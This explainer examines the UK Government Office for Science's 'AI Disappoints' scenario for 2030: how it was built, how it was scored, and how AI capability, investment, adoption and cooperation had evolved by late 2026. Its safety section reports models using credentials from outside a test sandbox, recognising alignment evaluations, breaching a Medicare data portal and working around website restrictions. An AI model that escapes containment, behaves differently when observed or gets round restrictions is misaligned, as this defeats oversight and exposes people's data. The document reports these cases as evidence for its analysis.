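# "AI Disappoints": the UK Government Office for Science's scenario of stalled frontier AI by 2030

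## The scenario and how it was made

"AI Disappoints" is a scenario for 2030 in which the most advanced artificial intelligence improves more slowly than many people expected. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on science and runs the government's foresight work, wrote it in 2023 as one of five scenarios. In it, AI systems write better text than they did in 2023, but they still make factual mistakes, struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight. Investors have moved to fusion energy and quantum computing. Safety research has advanced because slow development gave researchers time. Some skilled people benefit from AI and some people fall victim to criminals who misuse it, but most people feel indifferent.

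The scenario first appeared in October 2023, in *Future risks of frontier AI* (the 2023 paper) by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The next month, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit, where governments including those of the United States and China discussed the risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day. GO-Science wrote the paper to give policymakers a shared account of what these models could do, what they might do next and the different ways the rest of the decade could turn out. It gathered the evidence between April and September.

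The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the full report, describes the same five scenarios at greater length. It is dated January 2024, but GO-Science published it only on 28 April 2025. Each scenario in it includes a list of "key turning points in 2025", which the public first read when a third of that year had passed. On 15 June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the 2026 report, replaced the whole set. GO-Science kept the method but rewrote every scenario.

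### Five futures, none of them a forecast

The other four scenarios of 2023 all assume more capable AI:

- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release powerful autonomous systems, and both accidents and deliberate attacks follow.
- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms sell capable but narrow systems that automate many jobs, and the public turns against them.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", many different actors, authoritarian states among them, run moderately capable systems, and the authorities cannot keep up with the misuse.
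- In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a big lab launches what looks like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and nobody can test it for every use.

A scenario describes a possible future, without giving it a probability, so that planners can check whether their plans would still work in it. GO-Science preferred scenarios to forecasts, which state what will probably happen and can turn out to be wrong. Its 2023 paper called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that has to rely on assumptions about the future and often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. GO-Science also expected the real 2030 to contain elements of all five scenarios.

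If anything, GO-Science leaned towards expecting AI to keep improving. The full report lists trends that its experts thought fairly certain and that readers should assume in the background of every scenario, including that frontier models will keep getting more capable over the next few years. "AI Disappoints" is therefore not a British government prediction that AI would stall.

Each scenario had to meet three criteria. It had to be plausible, meaning that the experts GO-Science spoke to generally felt it could happen by 2030 and that the text could explain how the world got there. It had to be stretching, which meant uncomfortable in places and some distance from what officials considered business as usual. It also had to be "policy off", GO-Science's term for leaving out any new UK government policy, so that officials could use the scenario to examine what a new regulation would do.

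The policy-off rule also explains why none of the five futures is a good one. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so a good 2030 without it would have seemed implausible to them. It would also have given officials little to test. GO-Science still thought a good future was possible and described one separately, with higher productivity and better public services. It also conceded that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible.

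This is a sensible way to build a testing tool, but someone who reads only the five scenarios gets a gloomier view than GO-Science held. GO-Science seems to have come to agree, since in 2026 it added "Augmented Growth", a scenario of broad economic gains, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with several variables that nobody can measure well. The analyst lists the possible states of each variable, then discards inconsistent combinations. More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and peer review.

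The team first listed things that nobody could foresee about AI, such as whether systems would improve themselves, whether training data would run short, and how the public would feel. The full report says there were initially 27 of these "sub-uncertainties", but its table lists 28. The team then grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both very important to the future of AI and hard to foresee. The five are capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context.

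For each critical uncertainty, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. GO-Science admits that this is an "unrealistically binary simplification", but accepted it because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each already give 2⁵ = 32.

To shorten the list, the team checked each outcome against every outcome of the other four factors and ruled out pairs that could not plausibly occur together. There are 40 pairs in total, and each appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted to select five.

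GO-Science wanted the experts' vote to produce a final set of scenarios that was "sufficiently diverse and interesting". It did not ask them for the five most likely scenarios, so the inclusion of "AI Disappoints" is no evidence that they expected a slowdown.

In the last stage, the team restored detail that the two-outcome scheme had left out. The team gave each scenario a narrative and a score from 1 to 5 on each critical uncertainty, instead of choosing between two extremes. GO-Science warns that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives because it worked quickly to be ready for the summit.

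### The scores

The ends of the scale have the following meanings. "Compute" is the computing power that developers need to train and run models.

| Critical uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Generative AI improves gradually. Systems answer requests under human oversight and do not improve themselves. | A first AGI acts without human input, including in the physical world. It sets its own goals and improves itself. |
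| Access | Controlled: big technology firms own most systems and run them centrally. Each model takes more investment and compute, and data and chips are scarce. | Open: there are more start-ups and open-source developers, and more people run models locally. Each model takes less investment and compute, and inputs are plentiful. |
| Safety | Safety work lags behind AI development. Models are harder to interpret and can be biased, and some critical systems depend on them anyway. | Safety measures work and keep pace. Models are interpretable and follow widely accepted values, and critical systems use AI only where people have good reason to trust it. |
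| Use | Businesses develop few attractive AI products, AI plays a smaller part in daily life, and public feeling is negative. | AI is part of many daily routines, businesses are open about using it, and public feeling is positive. |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their regulations diverge. Conflict and supply disruption are more common. | Countries share resources and align their regulations. Conflict and supply disruption are less common. |

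GO-Science scored the five scenarios as follows.

| Critical uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"AI Disappoints" has the lowest possible score for capability, which still means gradual improvement. Its access score of 1 means the big firms are firmly in control. Safety is high at 4, and use is low at 2. Global cooperation scores 3, the middle of the scale but the highest of any scenario in the set.

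No other scenario scores below 3 on capability, so an official in 2023 who wanted to test a policy against slower AI progress had only this one to use. The scenario combines the slowdown with control by big firms, a good safety record and low use of AI. It matters whether these would really occur together, because the official could not test the policy against the slowdown alone.

### A combination the experts did not favour

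The workshop experts ruled out impossible pairs of outcomes and judged which outcomes fitted together best. They matched low capability with open access and less safety. They reasoned that if breakthroughs stop and larger models stop bringing gains, open-source developers will catch up with the big labs. They also thought misuse could still grow even if systems were weak, especially if there were many different ones and regulators struggled to cover them all. "AI Disappoints" instead combines low capability with controlled access and high safety.

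The scenario differs from the experts' expectations on more than capability. The experts also associated low use with open access and less safety. They expected controlled, safe systems to be widely used, because big firms are good at selling technology and people trust products that work. In the scenario, systems are controlled and fairly safe, but few people use them much. Only the cooperation score fits the experts' expectations, since they thought countries would cooperate more easily over systems that were safe and under control.

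This doesn't make the scenario incoherent, because the experts were saying which outcomes fitted best, and a second-best combination can still be possible. "AI 'Wild West'" already covered open and poorly controlled systems at moderate capability, so a version with weaker systems would have added less variety to the set.

The high safety score is the easier part to defend. The experts said that less safety also fitted high capability, because safety work and regulation tend to lag behind fast progress. If they were right, slow progress should give safety work a chance to catch up, as it does in "AI Disappoints". Their worry about weak systems was misuse, which GO-Science counted under the level and distribution of use, not under safety. Technically sound systems that criminals can still exploit can therefore reasonably score 4 for safety.

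The access score is harder to justify, and the scenario's text does not settle the matter because it appears inconsistent about how small developers fare. In one passage, the labs' setbacks leave room in the market for open-source developers to catch up. But in the list of turning points for 2025, an "AI bust" bankrupts many start-ups and the market consolidates around big technology firms.

The two passages can be reconciled. The bust comes in 2025, and the catching up could come later. Start-ups and open-source developers are also different groups. A large company can publish its models for anyone to adapt, as Meta had already done with Llama 2 in 2023, so ownership can become more concentrated while good models become easier to get. GO-Science may have seen the difficulty, because the 2023 paper, whose shorter text has no bust, refers to "smaller scale developers", while the full report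 refers to "open source developers". On balance, experts in 2023 also expected that open-source models would not catch up with the leading labs, which had far more money, data and compute. That supports controlled access in general, but less clearly in a stall, when extra money and compute may no longer give the labs much of a lead.

Even on the most charitable reading, a score of 1 looks too low, and a 2 or a 3 would have described the text better. The controlled end of the axis stands for higher investment in each model as well as for big firms, but in "AI Disappoints" investors leave. Open-source developers who are catching up also belong towards the other end.

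GO-Science later revised one of the two pairings. Its 2026 report matches lower capability with higher security, its new name for the safety axis, though it repeats the warning that malicious use could grow anyway. The report still matches lower capability with wider access, but notes that a slowdown does not guarantee that open models will catch up. "Slow Burn", the successor to "AI Disappoints", no longer has the lowest score for access. The 2026 set also contains a second slow-progress scenario, "Open Frontier", with capability at 1, access at 5 and security at 2. The experts of 2023 had found this combination the most natural for a world of weak AI, but none of the original five scenarios had it.

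## Stalled capability and falling investment: assumptions and events

"AI Disappoints" describes a stall that feeds on itself: AI lets its investors down, they leave, and their departure slows it further. GO-Science spread the story over several headings in the full report. In causal order, it runs like this:

1. High-quality training data runs short.
2. Models keep making factual errors and keep struggling with tasks that take several steps.
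3. In 2025, developers delay a number of high-profile systems because of these errors, and the media deride them for over-promising.
4. Investors pull out quickly, and this "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis.
5. Fusion energy and quantum computing make modest advances at about the same time, so investors move their money there.
6. Developers have less money to fix the remaining faults, and progress slows again.

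The scenario links the data shortage to the errors only loosely. GO-Science wrote only that the shortage contributed to the delay in solving accuracy problems, and did not explain why those problems were so hard to solve. It phrased the last step as a question for policymakers, but the story implies that the answer is yes, since many of its AI researchers despair because they think money would fix most of the faults.

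The full report describes a milder stall than the 2023 paper. In the 2023 paper, developers "weren't able to innovate far beyond current capabilities", which at the time meant models such as GPT-4. In the full report, they achieve "some innovation beyond current capabilities", though less than people expected. The milder wording fits better with the assumption of continued progress in all five scenarios, which allows for slow improvement but not for a near-standstill.

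### Four ways for progress to falter

In 2023, the leading labs improved their models mainly by scaling, which means training larger models with more data and compute. Researchers had found fairly regular relationships between these inputs and performance, known as scaling laws. GO-Science wrote in the 2023 paper that this approach would probably falter only if one of four things happened:

- Even the leading labs could not get enough compute.
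- The scaling laws reached a plateau, so that larger models stopped bringing gains.
- The labs ran out of high-quality training data.
- People and businesses adopted AI more slowly, or less, than expected.

"AI Disappoints" includes a data shortage and weak adoption, but not a compute shortage. The persistent AI errors it describes look much like a plateau in capability. One of these conditions would have been enough for the scenario, so it does not depend on the data shortage alone.

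The experts GO-Science consulted disagreed about how far scaling could go. Some thought that more compute, data and money would produce the necessary breakthroughs with existing designs. Others thought that scaling had limits and that developers would need new designs and better hardware to maintain the pace of progress. However, they generally did not expect data or compute to limit the next generation of models.

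### Data ran short, but training changed

The 2023 paper cites an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. GO-Science also described the risk of model collapse, in which new models learn the mistakes of older ones and perform worse as AI-written text fills training datasets.

The supply of text is still a limit. In the 2026 report, GO-Science noted that the datasets for leading language models had grown 2.7-fold a year, and that public text written by people might run out before 2030. But developers have found ways to improve models with less text. Until mid-2024, most gains came from using more data and compute in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Since then, the largest gains have come from later stages, especially from training models to reason before they answer.

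Much of this reasoning training works by trial and error. Developers give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, software checks them, and the training makes the kind of reasoning behind the successful ones more likely. Developers therefore need good problems and reliable checks more than they need new text. They also use synthetic (computer-generated) data. GO-Science thought these substitutes, together with images and video, might sustain scaling until 2030, but it was not sure.

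The scenario's premise about data was partly right about the shortage but has so far been wrong about its effect. The new training works best where software can check the answer, which largely explains what models still do badly.

### Multi-step tasks

The best-known measurements of multi-step work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to do it. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and work by themselves. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent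 usually finishes much faster than a person.

GO-Science put the time horizon of frontier models at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. The speed surprised even people who study it. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

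METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that GO-Science still cited in June.

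Recent results in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a long proof, are also very hard to reconcile with the scenario's premise that AI struggles with complex reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

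Software agents have changed just as much. GO-Science wrote in 2023 that AutoGPT, an early agent built on GPT-4, frequently got stuck in a loop. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

### Where the description still fits

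METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can grade the results. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its November update therefore included work that depends on judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

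The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result when it tested six models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard it applies to its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

These serious weaknesses support the scenario's claim that AI usually needs close human oversight, at least for open-ended work, but they are not evidence of a stall. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's test in October, averaging 65%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about a month.

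### How a disappointment could grow

The scenario also depends on investors making a slowdown worse. GO-Science did not quantify this feedback loop, so the numbers in the following example are the author's own and only illustrate it.

Suppose AI falls 10% short of what investors expected. They cut funding, and the cut causes a further shortfall 0.4 times as large, or 4%. Investors react to that as well, which costs another 1.6%, and so on. If the initial shortfall is *s* and each further shortfall is *k* times the one before, the total is:

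*s* + *ks* + *k*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *k*)

With *s* = 10% and *k* = 0.4, this comes to 16.7%, and with *k* = 0.8 it would be 50%. The formula works only when *k* is below 1. At 1 or above, each round's loss is at least as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit. In practice, the losses would stop once progress had fallen to zero.

The size of *k* depends on how strongly investors react to bad news and on how much progress depends on their money. It is smaller if developers can fund themselves from sales, or if cheap improvements in training bring large gains. Without an initial disappointment (*s* is zero), the loop does not start. The loop can also run in the other direction, with better results than expected attracting more money, which pays for more progress, and the years after 2023 look much more like this.

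### Where the money went

In 2023, it was reasonable to think investors might pull back. Global corporate investment in AI had fallen from $276 billion in 2021 to $190 billion in 2022, according to the full report. Visits to ChatGPT's website also fell for three months in a row in 2023. GO-Science expected investment to keep rising in the short term but thought it could later slow or become volatile.

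There was no AI bust in 2025. GO-Science noted in its 2026 report that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 as they built data centres and other AI infrastructure. Revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, grew several-fold from one year to the next. The building continued in 2026. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of an upward revision in US growth to AI-driven business investment.

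Anthropic floated on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The closest event to the bust so far is the fall in AI shares that same autumn. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, dropped 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), described investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

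The scenario includes doubts about returns, but its investors pull out because AI systems arrive late and are inaccurate, whereas in 2026 developers were releasing stronger models every few months. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money but do not by themselves stop construction. Anthropic still found buyers for its shares two weeks after the worst day. The market correction that GO-Science dated to 2025 did not happen. An AI bust before 2030 remains quite possible, and GO-Science has included a 2028 correction in "Slow Burn".

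The scenario's shift of investment from AI to fusion and quantum computing has even less support. GO-Science imagined investors with limited funds having to choose between technologies and taking their money out of AI. Fusion and quantum firms can raise money without that happening, and AI spending has risen so much that they cannot have drawn investment away from AI in the way the scenario describes.

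### Could progress still slow before 2030?

The strongest argument for a slowdown starts with compute. In the 2026 report, GO-Science cited research suggesting that much of the growth in time horizons may come from equally rapid growth in developers' use of compute. If compute grows more slowly, time horizons may too. Developers depend on a highly concentrated chip industry, and the data centres they plan will be among the largest infrastructure projects in history. GO-Science warned that compute, data and energy could be significant constraints in many futures.

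GO-Science also cited an estimate that progress could slow because each new model takes longer to develop. Investors would then wait longer for their returns, and some might stop investing. Delays could therefore start the same loop as in "AI Disappoints", even if no product failed.

Labs may also be unable to repeat part of the recent acceleration. Reasoning training used little compute at first, so labs could multiply the amount quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their total compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Gains in coding and mathematics may also not carry over to work that software cannot check. GO-Science thought AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks might arrive well after 2030 if current designs have fundamental limits.

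The main reply is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

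Outsiders cannot fully check this reply. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding also covers only one company over a short period. Faster research can reduce the compute a given model needs, but it does not quickly produce power stations or chip factories, so the argument from compute and energy seems the strongest of the four. It is a reason to take a slowdown later in the decade seriously, though there was little sign of one in December 2026.

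A slowdown would also begin from a much higher level of capability than GO-Science assumed in 2023. If progress had stopped in December 2026, developers would still have had agents that can do a week's software work. Progress could still slow and AI could remain weak in judgment, as the scenario assumes, but its assumption that AI broadly struggles with multi-step reasoning is already out of date.

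The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked in May and June 2026 about a version of slow progress in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) forecasts what would follow in that world but gives no probability that it will come about. The median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Even the lower figure is more than twice the nearly $21 billion reported for 2025.

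## Limited use, safety and cooperation: assumptions and events

AI can disappoint because it cannot do the work or because organisations fail to use what it can do. "AI Disappoints" includes both problems, and much of the scenario would still make sense if only the second occurred.

In the full report, GO-Science blamed weak systems for unsound decisions that harm people, and for leaving most jobs unchanged. It traced other problems to the users. Many companies have not organised their data to suit AI and lack the skills to do so. Old IT systems also get in the way. Access to training is unequal, so some workers benefit while many others struggle with "temperamental" tools. Even in 2030, only people who have overcome these practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents.

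The scenario attributes low use and weak productivity growth both to AI's limited capability and to companies' failure to reorganise and train their staff. Capability gains since 2023 weaken the first explanation, but the second may still hold because companies can have better models without making those changes. In the new scenarios in its 2026 report, GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use, but it warns that adoption could remain low despite high capability if organisational, legal or cultural barriers persist.

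### The adoption ratings

In the scenario, the public is excited about AI in the early 2020s but quickly loses interest when the systems prove inaccurate. By 2030, better systems are returning to everyday software and services with little publicity. GO-Science rated how far different groups would have adopted frontier AI by then. The last column gives the range across the other four scenarios.

| Group or area | AI Disappoints | Other four scenarios |
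|---|---|---|
| Higher-skilled people | Medium | High in all four |
| Lower-skilled people | Low | Low to medium high |
| Large businesses | Medium | Medium to high |
| Start-ups | Medium | Medium low to high |
| Other small and medium-sized businesses | Low | Low to medium |
| Public sector | Low | Low to medium low |
| Automation of cognitive tasks | Medium | Medium to high |
| Automation of physical tasks | Low | Low to medium high |
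| UK overall | Low | Medium to medium high |
| Rest of the world | Low | Medium low to high |

GO-Science derived these ratings from the narrative, not from any measurement, and gave no percentage at which "low" becomes "medium", so no survey can strictly confirm or refute them. Even with a clear threshold, some would be poor tests of the scenario. Low use in the public sector, for example, would fit almost any of the five futures. The ratings for higher-skilled people, the UK and the rest of the world are more distinctive because they are lower here than in any other scenario.

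### Many users, little use

The largest recent survey of British firms, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) from 15 to 28 June 2026, received responses from 38,637 businesses, or 26.7% of those contacted. According to the ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), 29% of businesses used at least one AI technology, up 8 percentage points in a year. The share was 49% among businesses with 250 or more employees. Among those with at least 10 employees, it has risen from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35%.

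Two other official surveys give similar totals. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported its finding that the share of firms using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 86% of businesses handled digitised data and that 41% of those used AI, which is about 35% of all businesses.

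Executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The ONS attributes such differences partly to what each survey asks. An executive may count any use in the company, while other surveys ask about particular technologies or business functions.

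Individuals also use AI more than the business figures suggest, and the public does not appear to have lost interest. In an ONS survey of Great Britain between 6 May and 28 June 2026, 55% of employed and self-employed people said they used it for work or education. In the 2023 paper, GO-Science cited an earlier ONS survey in which 50% of adults said they did not use AI at all, but that survey covered a different population, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. GO-Science noted in 2026 that ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025.

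The scenario is closer to the evidence on how deeply firms use AI. Among AI-using businesses with 10 or more employees, only 10% told ONS that they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all businesses that size. The average adopter used 1.6 AI technologies, up from 1.4 in 2023, though this is a crude measure because a firm can do a great deal with one language model. Only 15% of adopters said that more than half of their employees used AI in their daily work.

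The reasons also resemble the scenario's. ONS found that lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, and only 11% of businesses with 10 or more employees had given AI training to more than half of their workforce. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Just Plug & Play* that good management practices were more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets, for instance, were more likely to use AI. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply try new things sooner, but it suggests that cheaper or better models will not be enough to get every firm to adopt AI. However, 41% of businesses with 10 or more employees reported no barriers at all.

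"Low" is therefore a poor description of how many people and firms use AI, but most British firms still do fairly little with it.

### Faster tasks and national productivity

In the scenario, AI brings "only marginal improvements in productivity", which is consistent with most firms' experience so far. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Roughly half of the expected productivity gain would come from higher output and the rest from lower employment.

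National figures do not show a clear AI boom either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years, when AI use grew quickly. Building data centres adds to GDP, but it does not show that the people using AI get more done. In the UK, the ONS is still working out how to reflect AI in its economic statistics and plans to recommend by March 2027 whether a separate AI account is feasible and useful.

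Studies of particular tasks have found much larger effects. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant increased the problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

Such a gain can almost disappear in a national total. Suppose a third of workers use AI for a fifth of their working time and get 15% more done in that time. These shares are only illustrative. If everything else stays the same, total output rises by:

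1/3 × 1/5 × 15% = 1%

Over three years, that is about a third of a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among normal economic fluctuations. The gain is smaller if the work has to wait for someone else's approval, or if employees use the saved time for something that adds no output.

Measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the "productivity J-curve". Firms first spend time on training and on reorganising their work, and the statistics count those hours as a cost but mostly miss the value of what they create. Free software is also hard to count in GDP because it has no market price.

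Some of the reported gains may also be illusory. The British Chambers of Commerce found that firms were saving staff time with AI, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). But people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is a good reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

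On the evidence up to December 2026, "marginal" is still about right for the whole economy. The scenario's main explanation, that AI systems are unreliable and cannot do complex tasks, has held up much less well. Shallow use now explains more of the result, and that could change quite quickly if firms reorganise around AI.

### Would companies hide their AI?

In GO-Science's scenario, some companies avoid disclosing their use of AI in case it hurts sales. This hidden use attracts less scrutiny, so online addiction and polarisation get worse.

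There is some evidence for the motive. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions*, found that people were less willing to buy when a description mentioned AI. The effect was stronger for products that people saw as risky. But the experiments measured intentions, and people may behave differently when they spend money.

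Companies' public behaviour often suggests the opposite. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for making false or misleading claims about their use of AI. Both firms evidently thought AI would attract clients. A bank or a toy maker might judge differently, and successful concealment would be hard to find in a survey. The scenario's claim therefore remains plausible for some products but has little direct support.

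People may conceal their AI use from employers more often than from customers. The ONS suggests that individual use is higher than business use partly because employees use AI tools independently. The UK government survey found that 17% of AI-using businesses had no AI policy, which leaves their staff to decide for themselves.

The lukewarm public that the scenario describes, whose main worry is climate change, seems less likely than it did in 2023. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. People can use a technology every week and still want the government to restrain it. In the US, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI before the 2026 midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms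 and AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the issues.

### Does slow progress make AI safer?

The scenario's first hopeful assumption is that slow development gives safety researchers time to make "a number of breakthroughs". This fits the workshop experts' view that safety work tends to lag behind fast progress.

But safety research also costs money, and in this scenario investors are leaving. GO-Science did not explain why a lab that could no longer afford to fix its products would keep paying for safety work. It did address the effect of funding cuts on safety research in another scenario, "Slow Burn", where investment cutbacks had constrained that research. It still gave "Slow Burn" a high security score of 4, partly because defensive uses of AI generally keep up with attacks.

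Fast progress has not prevented improvements in safety. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model contained. Anthropic's new model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But such results are getting harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the new model, it considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

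Events outside the tests were less encouraging. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

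The number of disclosed incidents depends on how many agents are running and how open companies are, so it cannot measure safety by itself. The kind of failure is more informative. In "AI Disappoints", apart from deliberate misuse, people are harmed because AI is inaccurate. The agents of 2026 caused trouble because they were capable enough to get past barriers, and a stalled technology would have produced fewer such cases. This partly supports the scenario's high safety score, though GO-Science gave a different reason for it. Weaker systems can do less damage, whether or not researchers make any breakthroughs.

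### Cooperation between countries

The second hopeful assumption is that, towards the late 2020s, countries become more willing to work together. In the scenario, climate change is getting worse, and some harms from AI have become serious enough to require action. A shortage of AI and other technical skills weakens Britain's position and could force it to compete for skilled migrants.

The AI summits that followed the 2023 meeting in Britain had mixed results. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China, endorsed a declaration. Its commitments were voluntary, however, and Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his country rejected global governance of AI.

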